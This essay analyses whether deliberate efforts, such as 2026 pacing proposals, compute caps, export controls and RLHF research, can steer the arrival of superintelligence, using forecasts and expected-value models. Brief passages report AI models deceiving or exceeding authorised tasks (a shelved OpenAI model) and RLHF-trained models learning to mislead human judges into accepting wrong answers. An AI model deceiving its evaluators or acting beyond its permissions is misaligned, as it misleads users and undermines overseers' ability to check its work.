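Early forecasts of the atomic bomb were also much better on some points than on others. Ord compares the British report of 1941 with what happened. The report predicted an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT, about a quarter of the Hiroshima bomb's power, but the American plants for separating uranium cost more than forty times its estimate. In late 1942 Bush expected bombs around the beginning of 1945, and the first was ready that July, but his cost estimate was wrong by a factor of five. Both forecasts were good enough to show that a government should take the bomb seriously, but they would have been little use for budgeting.

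Larger studies are less encouraging. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analyzed tens of thousands of predictions from nearly 300 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than guessing and worse than simple statistical rules. In a 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Muehlhauser reviewed older long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found that he could learn little from them, because most were too vague to check and few forecasters had said how confident they were. His review therefore leaves open how accurate careful long-range forecasts would be.

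AI has been hard to predict even a few years ahead. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Anyone who used these forecasts to decide when to start safety work would have started too late.

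### When the danger is only a few years away

Nobody can work out a success rate from this record. When Sinick asked readers for more cases, one replied that many cases on the list were known for their foresight or impact, so the ratio of successes to failures was almost meaningless. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong. Other readers suggested preparations that had gone wrong, such as the thousands of bunkers that Albania built against an invasion that never came. Successes can also go unnoticed, because people who prevent a disaster often leave no evidence that it would have happened.

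Choosing cases by their fame should favour actions that look prescient and effective, which makes it more informative that both of Grace's cases proved weaker than their reputations on close examination. Szilárd showed real foresight, but it had little effect, while the Asilomar scientists acted effectively against a danger that barely existed. This counts against confidence in plans aimed at one distant event, though the evidence is modest because Korzekwa's whole search took only 10 to 20 hours. We can infer little from it about attempts to prepare for something close.

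By late 2026, work on superintelligence no longer looks much like the cases Grace and Korzekwa set out to find. On Korzekwa's scale, a danger 20 years away scores 9.6 for years in advance, one 10 years away scores 7.1, and an immediate one scores 2.75. Moving a danger from 20 years away to the present lowers the overall score by about three points on its own. Many AI researchers now share the concern, as many biologists did in 1975. Engineers can also run tests on today's systems, whereas Szilárd had to speculate about a reaction nobody had observed.

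Grace describes a way to get feedback on efforts to prevent a disaster without letting it happen. Suppose people fear that climate change will stop the ocean current that warms Europe. They can't test this by stopping the current, but if they know that carbon dioxide makes it more likely, they can measure carbon dioxide and see whether their policies reduce it. Grace found no strong example of this kind of feedback in the Asilomar case or in AI in 2015. There are plenty of AI measurements now, and the rate at which AI agents exceed their permissions might serve this purpose. But the link between such measurements and the eventual danger is still much less certain than that between carbon dioxide and temperature.

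A nearby danger also leaves less time to recover from a slow start. Szilárd lost several weeks between his first letter to Paris and his cable, and the French published in that time. Ord draws a similar warning from Soviet spies, who obtained important American and British ideas between about two months and two years after each discovery. If rivals learn an AI laboratory's methods as quickly, a laboratory that puts off safety research until it has nearly built superintelligence may have only that long to do the research before a rival catches up. Ord therefore argues that researchers should work on safety while making AI more capable.

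## What attempts to shape AI have changed so far

Several AI companies started with a plan much like the one Ord recommends, to build powerful AI and make it safe at the same time. Other people have tried to slow AI down, keep the best chips from China or pass laws. The test of each attempt is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so estimates of the effect come from models, comparisons between developers and sometimes little more than informed guesswork.

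### Open letters, essays and a late training run

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, that year. The letter probably had no direct effect on the timing of AI development. It may have helped to get governments interested in AI safety, since Britain held an international summit on the subject that November, but ChatGPT had already drawn much of their attention.

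By 2026 some of the pressure to slow down came from inside AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 of their employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown, and they wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower improvement in AI models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly added their support, while the White House pushed back.

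Anthropic then unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding it, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment.

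OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for something new. OpenAI's research may have been delayed by less than that, because its engineers could carry on with the next model. The decision had a clearer effect on design than on timing, since customers never got the model that failed.

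### How six weeks shrink to two or three days

Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

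The model simulates the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. Computing power grows along a fixed path of about 180 per cent a year, while AI systems steadily get better at judging which experiments are worth running, according to *AI Takeoff* by ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model. To estimate a policy's effect, the modellers compare the dates at which AI reaches a given ability with and without the policy, and report the median delay across a wide range of assumptions.

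Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks changes very little in this loop, because researchers keep their existing systems, chips and ideas, and smaller experiments continue. A simpler formula from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how the loss can be so small. In it, software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or artificial, and C is the computing power available for research. Suppose the missing model would have made research labour 12 per cent more productive. Research would then have gone about 6 per cent faster, because 1.12^0.55 is 1.064, so 42 days without the model would set progress back by about two and a half days. The 12 per cent is an illustration and not one of Lifland's inputs, but his result also implies that each new model is only a little more useful for research than the last.

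Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different losses. A company that releases its next product six weeks late may lose customers for six weeks, while its researchers lose only a few days. Delaying a pretraining run is therefore an expensive way to gain a little time. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If better security stops somebody from stealing the model, that could matter far more than three days.

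The baseline is uncertain too. In ronbodkin's variant, AI systems are slow to learn which results have real value outside the laboratory, and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029. If they learn as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the same variant gives June 2027. Changing that one assumption moves the date by 20 months, so the delay of two to three days is only a rough estimate. It is safer to conclude that the delay is much shorter than six weeks, because research carried on.

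### What a coordinated slowdown would change

A company that slows down alone can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead, since its rivals carry on. A rule that binds every American company replaces that limit with the American lead over China, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than six to twelve months.

The kind of rule also matters. Amodei proposes that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to develop more capable ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Because the wait applies to every new model, the total delay can be longer than a single wait, but it is still modest because research continues with the best model already in use. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran this policy through the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and they point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or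 two.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose restricting computing power instead. Companies would report how they use their chips, an independent auditor would check the reports, and no company could use more than about 15 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable. In their example of a company today, that share is 64 per cent. We can roughly estimate the effect of such a cut with Tadepalli's formula. Progress would fall to about 52 per cent of its former speed if labour stayed the same, or to 23 per cent if the AI systems doing the research had to share the smaller allowance and labour fell in the same proportion.

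| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
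| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent. The group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, which might bias its estimates, although its low estimate for Anthropic's delay does not make slowing down look effective. The ranking of the measures is easier to trust than the number of days. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a cap slows research immediately while waiting periods have more lasting benefits, and they would ideally use both.

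Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. It believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a slowdown in America would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. If that is right, the American lead would shrink more slowly than a comparison of the two countries' own research suggests.

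### Moving effort to safety

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive without changing when superintelligence arrives. Anthropic moved a hundred engineers to other work in an attempt to do this, but the effect of so few people is hard to detect in the progress of a whole industry, and nobody has published an estimate of it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a larger shift of computing power to safety research. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. If the extra computing power for safety comes from the customers' share, capabilities arrive on the same dates, but people know more about safety by then. In Gan's baseline, making this shift early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is smaller.

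These two results are nearly the same improvement, because Gan's policy roughly halves the hazard in both cases. Halving a hazard that accumulates over time turns the chance of survival into its square root. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, and the square root of 0.75 is about 0.87, which would make the chance of catastrophe 50 and 13 per cent. Whether a real company could achieve this depends on how much a given amount of research improves safety. Nobody knows that figure, so Gan has to assume one. The model is good evidence against the idea that only delay can help, but it can't show how large the benefit would be.

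An auditor would also have to decide which research counts as safety research, which is hard because the best-known safety research also made AI much easier to sell. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest avoiding the question by making companies publish everything they produce with the computing power set aside for safety. A company would then have little reason to present valuable capabilities work as safety research, since its rivals could read it.

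### Training from human feedback

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Amodei, published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted AI to learn goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, which they considered part of making AI safe. A person watches two short clips of an AI's behaviour and chooses the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If clip A scores r_A and clip B scores r_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a clip that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The AI then practises to raise its score. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

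OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The largest models trained this way made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when answers had to come from a supplied text. Later that year OpenAI used a similar process to make ChatGPT.

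Training AI with human feedback was a success by the definition of steering, because researchers set out to make AI follow human judgements more closely and it did. Critics argue that it also turned an awkward research tool into a mass-market product, which attracted heavy investment and left less time to solve the harder problems. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that somebody would soon have made language models useful anyway, and that simple methods had to come before more ambitious alignment research. He also thought that holding the work back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making later progress more sudden.

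The history partly supports Christiano on timing. Google had built a conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 but chose not to release it, months before ChatGPT came out. With several companies so close, human feedback probably brought the chatbot boom forward by months or a year or two. Nobody has measured this, and a year matters more now than it seemed to in 2017.

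It is also unclear how much safer the method made AI. It made systems less likely to insult people or ignore their instructions, but a model trained to please human judges can learn to persuade them instead of being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that such training made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task. When people approve wrong answers, further training on their feedback can reinforce the errors. Human feedback is good evidence that engineers can shape behaviour they can judge, but much weaker evidence that they can shape systems whose work people can't check.

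### Whether the warnings created the race

Aaronson's suggestion that warnings about AI helped to create the companies now building it has a good deal of support. Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, writes that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk in 2014, and that Musk then set out to build such AI himself. He and others founded OpenAI the following year. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021 because they wanted to build AI more carefully.

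Amodei defends that decision with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that if a responsible practice helps a company recruit good people, its competitors will want to copy the practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that other companies almost always become more interested after a few recruits do this. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the whole field.

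This acceleration may now be large. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have bought more computing power for its researchers to use. Either way, Anthropic was founded to reduce the danger and is now among the companies moving fastest towards it. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

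Defenders of the warnings can answer that other people would have built the technology anyway. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and published the transformer in 2017. They can also say that the warnings gave people longer to prepare. Suppose, using invented dates, that without the warnings superintelligence would have arrived in 2035 and serious work on safety would have begun in 2030. If with the warnings it arrives in 2029 and the work began in 2015, superintelligence comes six years sooner, but people have 14 years to prepare instead of five. Early years of preparation are worth less than late ones, because hardly anyone was working on the problem then and there was little to test. But the example shows that an earlier arrival alone doesn't prove that the warnings did more harm than good.

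A determinist can't make much use of this case, because determinism implies that the warnings could not have accelerated AI. If they did, a book and some essays changed who built AI and perhaps when. The case is much better evidence for the complexity objection, because in it people had a large influence in a direction they did not intend. Several of them are still trying to correct course, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who helped found OpenAI and both contributed comments to *Pacing the Frontier*.

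Warnings could also have backfired by making people take them less seriously. Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible people dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024, and that their demands for extreme action without enough evidence made a backlash inevitable. US policy did turn against AI regulation soon afterwards. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. But Trump also revoked many orders that had nothing to do with AI, so his election explains the change at least as well as the tone of the warnings does.

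### Export controls on chips

The most ambitious attempt to influence who builds superintelligence began in October 2022, when the American government restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that complied with them. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

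American export controls on AI chips appear to have had a large effect on computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. The controls don't account for all of this advantage, since American companies also have more money and might have bought more chips anyway. Smuggling has also weakened the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The best evidence that the controls still hurt Chinese developers is a 2024 statement by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

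The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Suppose the ratio had been nine to one since 2022, and both countries had equally good researchers who shared nothing. By Tadepalli's formula, American progress would have been about 2.7 times as fast, and after four years China would have been two and a half years behind. Amodei estimates the gap at only six to twelve months. Chips may matter less than the formula assumes, or Chinese companies may have made up most of the difference by learning from American ones. They can read published research and train a model on the answers of a better one, a method known as distillation. DeepSeek also found ways to train good models with less computing power. It might have had less reason to look for them if chips had been plentiful.

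The controls have probably kept Chinese developers some months further behind than they would otherwise be, but no study can yet separate this effect from other causes. The advantage may also grow. Parrack argues that as AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips in effect has more researchers, and it can also put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. He considers the possibility that China will pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies split the nine American units equally, each would still have more than twice as much computing power as all of China. The argument depends on the controls continuing to work, and a government that relaxes them to increase trade gives up some of the lead time that a slowdown would use.

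### Promises and bills

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety frameworks within eight months, which is the clearest case of the imitation that Amodei describes. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping while its competitors continued would not make the world safer. That November, the Center for AI Safety cited the withdrawal in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

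No public record shows that Anthropic's old commitment ever stopped a training run, so withdrawing it probably had little immediate effect on timing. Nine months later the company delayed a run even though no such commitment required it to. Delay was therefore still possible under competition, contrary to what a strict determinist might have predicted, but competition did make the company unwilling to bind itself in advance. Outsiders could no longer predict when it would stop, and competitors would need that predictability before they could agree to stop as well.

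On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would cross each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model.

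Because perplexity is a number, a company would find it harder to argue its way past a limit on it, but could easily manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one piece of test text in a hundred contained a Z, and the model gave each of those a probability of one in a billion, its perplexity would look about a fifth higher with almost no loss of ability. They think the limits would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI down. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to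 put more effort into that stage.

No company has yet agreed to a limit. The proposal's one visible result is that OpenAI and then Anthropic published data on how their models' scores had improved over time, which laboratories rarely share. To verify an agreement, rivals will need much more information of this kind. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei writes that the White House has advocated similar steps across the industry. He compares the evaluators to bank regulators, but Karpf doubts that such monitoring will achieve much, because bank regulators, unlike the evaluators, can impose serious penalties.

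Only governments can impose the penalties, and the US Congress has not done so. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main federal proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
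- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. None of these proposals is law, so they have had no direct effect. But the prospect of a law can change what companies do before it passes, as it did at DuPont, and that may be one reason AI companies have begun to propose limits for themselves.

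Timing may matter as much as content. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research before then, during 2027. A California bill would act sooner. According to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised on the bill, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for research from April 2027, and from the same date make them wait before using new models for that research. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 8 December, and it is still far from becoming law.

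The best available forecast of the combined effect these attempts might have comes from a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports that the panel gave a 19 per cent chance that deliberate slowing, voluntary or compulsory, will delay by at least a year the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything. Some of the forecasters thought that existing measures might already have caused a month's delay. They thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to try to slow AI, but less able to cause a long delay. They also thought the federal government would be more likely to act after AI had caused a catastrophe, but that acting then would help only if people could recover from it.

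## How much infeasibility lowers the expected benefit

How far a 19 per cent chance of a long delay should discourage anyone depends on how much is at stake, and on what an attempt might do if it goes wrong. A simple formula combines these considerations:

expected benefit = V × q × [s·g − (1 − s)·h]

V is the value at stake in the transition, and q is the probability that the process responds to deliberate action at all. s is the probability that a push goes the right way if the process does respond. A push in the right direction gains g and one in the wrong direction loses h, both as fractions of V. The determinist argues that q is small, while the complexity objection implies that s is close to one half. The Swift Centre's 19 per cent is not an estimate of q, because it also depends on whether anyone tries.

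Suppose that gains and harms are the same size. If someone who was certain of success now sees only an even chance that anyone can influence the transition, she should halve her estimate of the expected benefit. If she remains sure of influence but lowers s from 1 to 0.55, she should cut her estimate to a tenth, because a 55% chance of doing good minus a 45% chance of doing harm leaves 10%. At s = 0.5 the expected benefit is zero, however large V is. This table gives the share of the full benefit that remains.

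| Chance of the right direction (s) | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A low q alone reduces the expected benefit a thousandfold only if a sceptic is 99.9 per cent confident that nobody can influence the transition. The historical record doesn't support anything like that confidence, and even the founders of Mechanize accept that people may be able to delay a powerful technology.

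Doubt about direction has the same effect when s is 0.5005. But ignorance alone may not justify putting s so close to one half. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that researchers judge the direction correctly nine times in ten, and that otherwise they are guessing. Then s is 0.54, and 8 per cent of the benefit remains. If she instead thinks they are equally likely to be right nine times in ten or wrong nine times in ten, s is exactly 0.5 and the benefit disappears. Moderate doubts about direction can therefore cancel the whole benefit when there are specific reasons to expect harm, while moderate doubts about influence can only shrink it, because q is never negative.

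People who work on AI safety have guessed that s is low. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* gives a "maybe 60%" chance that the work has done more good than harm so far. It also quotes Karnofsky, who thinks the odds that his own actions do good overall are worse than 51 to 49. Muehlhauser, commenting on a 2021 essay by the effective altruist writer Linch about motivated reasoning, said that the AI projects he examined looked nearly as likely to do harm as good.

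If an action would do as much harm by backfiring as it would do good by working, a 60 per cent chance that it works leaves a fifth of the benefit of certain success, and a 51 per cent chance leaves a fiftieth. None of these people calculated the figure, and they were considering all possible consequences. The chance that a particular security measure makes a model harder to steal is surely much higher.

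The possible gain g and the possible harm h may differ in size, and a push is worth making only if s is above h/(g + h). If the harm is twice the gain, s has to exceed two thirds. Anything above 0.2 is enough if the harm is a quarter of the gain. This favours reversible measures, because people can limit the harm by stopping early. When s is 0.6 and the gain and harm start out equal, halving the harm doubles the expected benefit, as would raising s to 0.7.

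Trials can help even more. Suppose s is 0.55, and a trial reveals the true direction 80 per cent of the time. A government that goes ahead only after a favourable result has a 44 per cent chance of doing good and a 9 per cent chance of doing harm. This raises its expected benefit from 0.10 to 0.35, before subtracting the cost of the trial.

### How long the effect lasts

The value of a push also depends on how long its effect lasts. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very distant future. Tarsney distinguishes two doubts much like those about q and s. The control challenge is that nobody could substantially improve the far future even with the best possible information. The epistemic challenge is that some actions would improve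 it, but nobody can tell them apart from useless or harmful ones.

Tarsney finds the control challenge much less plausible. He argues that a person of ordinary abilities who knew the objective chances of every consequence of every action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. This is a good argument that ignorance limits people more than weakness does. A determinist could still reply that rival leaders would use the theorems and ignore the instructions.

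An improvement has a lasting effect only if it persists and the world would have stayed worse without it. If a laboratory adopts a safety rule two years before a law would have required it, the rule adds two years of safety, however long the laboratory keeps it.

Tarsney uses r for the yearly rate of events that wipe out the difference an action made. For small r, the difference lasts 1/r years on average, so an improvement worth v a year is worth about v/r in total. That is 50 years of benefit if r is 2 per cent, and 500 years if r is 0.2 per cent.

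*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that present trends no longer apply. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk implied roughly 0.2 per cent a year, or a 50 per cent chance within about 350 years. The paper uses a higher figure because those forecasts covered only catastrophes and explosive economic growth. Even 2 per cent a year looks low for the next decade, since superintelligence may be a few years away.

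Tarsney's main example compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements save a child's life for about $3,000, so the money saves about 333 lives, or about 10,000 healthy years at 30 years per life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of human extinction. Tarsney assumes that if humanity devoted all its working time to the problem for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for 20,000 of the roughly 10¹⁶ working hours in that period, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

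If people remain on Earth and live 6 billion healthy years each year, that increase is worth 0.00012 healthy years for every year the difference lasts. To match vitamin A, the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average, so r would have to be below 0.000000012. If people settle other stars, r only has to be below about 0.000135. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so over much of the range a tenfold fall in r makes the gain about 10,000 times as large.

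Tarsney chose 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to be pessimistic. If $1 million instead reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and a future Earth supports a hundred times as much value each year, r can be as high as 0.006 without any space travel. These two changes raise the threshold 500,000-fold, so the model is much more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for settling the question.

He concedes that the true figure could be even lower than his pessimistic one. The world might be so chaotic that nobody can predict an action's effects over decades, or so deterministic that people are already on a path they cannot change. His model's inputs depend on a view of these two objections to steering, so the model cannot test either of them.

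Tarsney suspects that r, the rate at which later events wipe out the difference an intervention made, is higher for changes to institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo such changes or might have made them anyway. Lock-in would greatly reduce r for values. But if a laboratory's decision has a 30 per cent chance of being reversed each year, it yields only about three years of benefit on average, unless lock-in happens before the reversal.

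### Lower than whose estimate?

How much infeasibility lowers the expected benefit depends on what the original estimate assumed. An enthusiast who multiplied the value of a good future by the size of the hoped-for improvement has assumed that q and s are both 1, and may need to lower the estimate a great deal. A more careful donor may already have used q = 0.3 and s = 0.7, which leaves 12 per cent of the full benefit. If an essay on determinism persuades her to lower q to 0.2, she should reduce her estimate by a third, to 8 per cent. Multiplying the 12 per cent by 0.2 would count the same doubt twice, because that figure already includes q.

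An expected value already accounts for the chance of failure, so it should not be systematically too high. But people often choose projects because the estimates for them are high. Linch describes an organisation that assesses 20 projects without bias and funds the two that look best. Those two estimates will tend to be too high, because errors in a project's favour help it reach the top. If all 20 projects are equally good, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit, the top project will on average look almost 1.9 units better than it is. This problem, known as the optimiser's curse, is worst where estimates are least accurate, as they are for superintelligence.

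Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, describes one correction in *Causes and uncertainty*. The correction gives less weight to estimates of more distant effects because they are more uncertain. Suppose that true values and errors both follow bell curves, and the errors have 99 times the variance of the true differences between projects. Then a project that appears to be 1,000 units better than average is probably only about 10 units better. The correction can therefore remove most of a very large estimate even if no one has argued that steering is impossible.

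### Can a problem be a thousand times harder?

A sceptic who wants more than a modest discount has to explain why this problem is so unusual. The EA Forum's *Tractability* defines tractability as the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve a problem. In a 2022 post there, Thomas Kwa argued that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. In his example, Amy and Bernard agree that one cause is 300 times larger than another, but Bernard suggests that it may also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks Bernard is making a very strong claim without noticing.

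Kwa measures tractability by the share of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10 per cent as typical. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than that, but such opportunities are rare. Solving a tenth of a problem ten times less tractable would take about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. For example, he says that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10 per cent chance of starting a colony on Mars.

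Kwa assumes logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of spending solves about the same share of the problem. One commenter asked whether this assumes the conclusion. It nearly does, because it rules out problems on which nobody makes progress until spending reaches a very high threshold. Another commenter gave Covid vaccines as an example. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither amount could supply billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal.

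Kwa also makes an exception for problems that may be unsolvable in theory and for those that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. A sceptic who thinks steering is inherently infeasible believes that superintelligence is one of these exceptions. Kwa's argument can't refute that view, but she does have to defend it. If she is 90 per cent confident that nobody can steer the transition, and otherwise considers it a typical problem, its expected tractability is still a tenth of the usual level.

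A bigger difficulty for Kwa's argument is that it assumes extra effort helps. He counts how many doublings of effort it takes to solve part of a problem, but if half of all AI safety projects make matters worse, doubling their number may achieve nothing, and ten doublings may not either. A commenter on his post made this point about wild animals, whose welfare is so poorly understood that nobody can tell whether an intervention helps them overall. The commenter added that people have spent little on finding out, so the problem may become more tractable. The same may be true of AI, where tests on current systems can reveal whether some measures help.

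### A model in which most projects do nothing

In 2023, Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause model that accounts for projects failing or backfiring. Users enter a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws 150,000 random combinations. If a project has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the program randomly determines whether it works in each simulation and records a gain, a loss or nothing, rather than reducing every result by 30 per cent. This distinguishes a project that always does a little good from one that nearly always does nothing.

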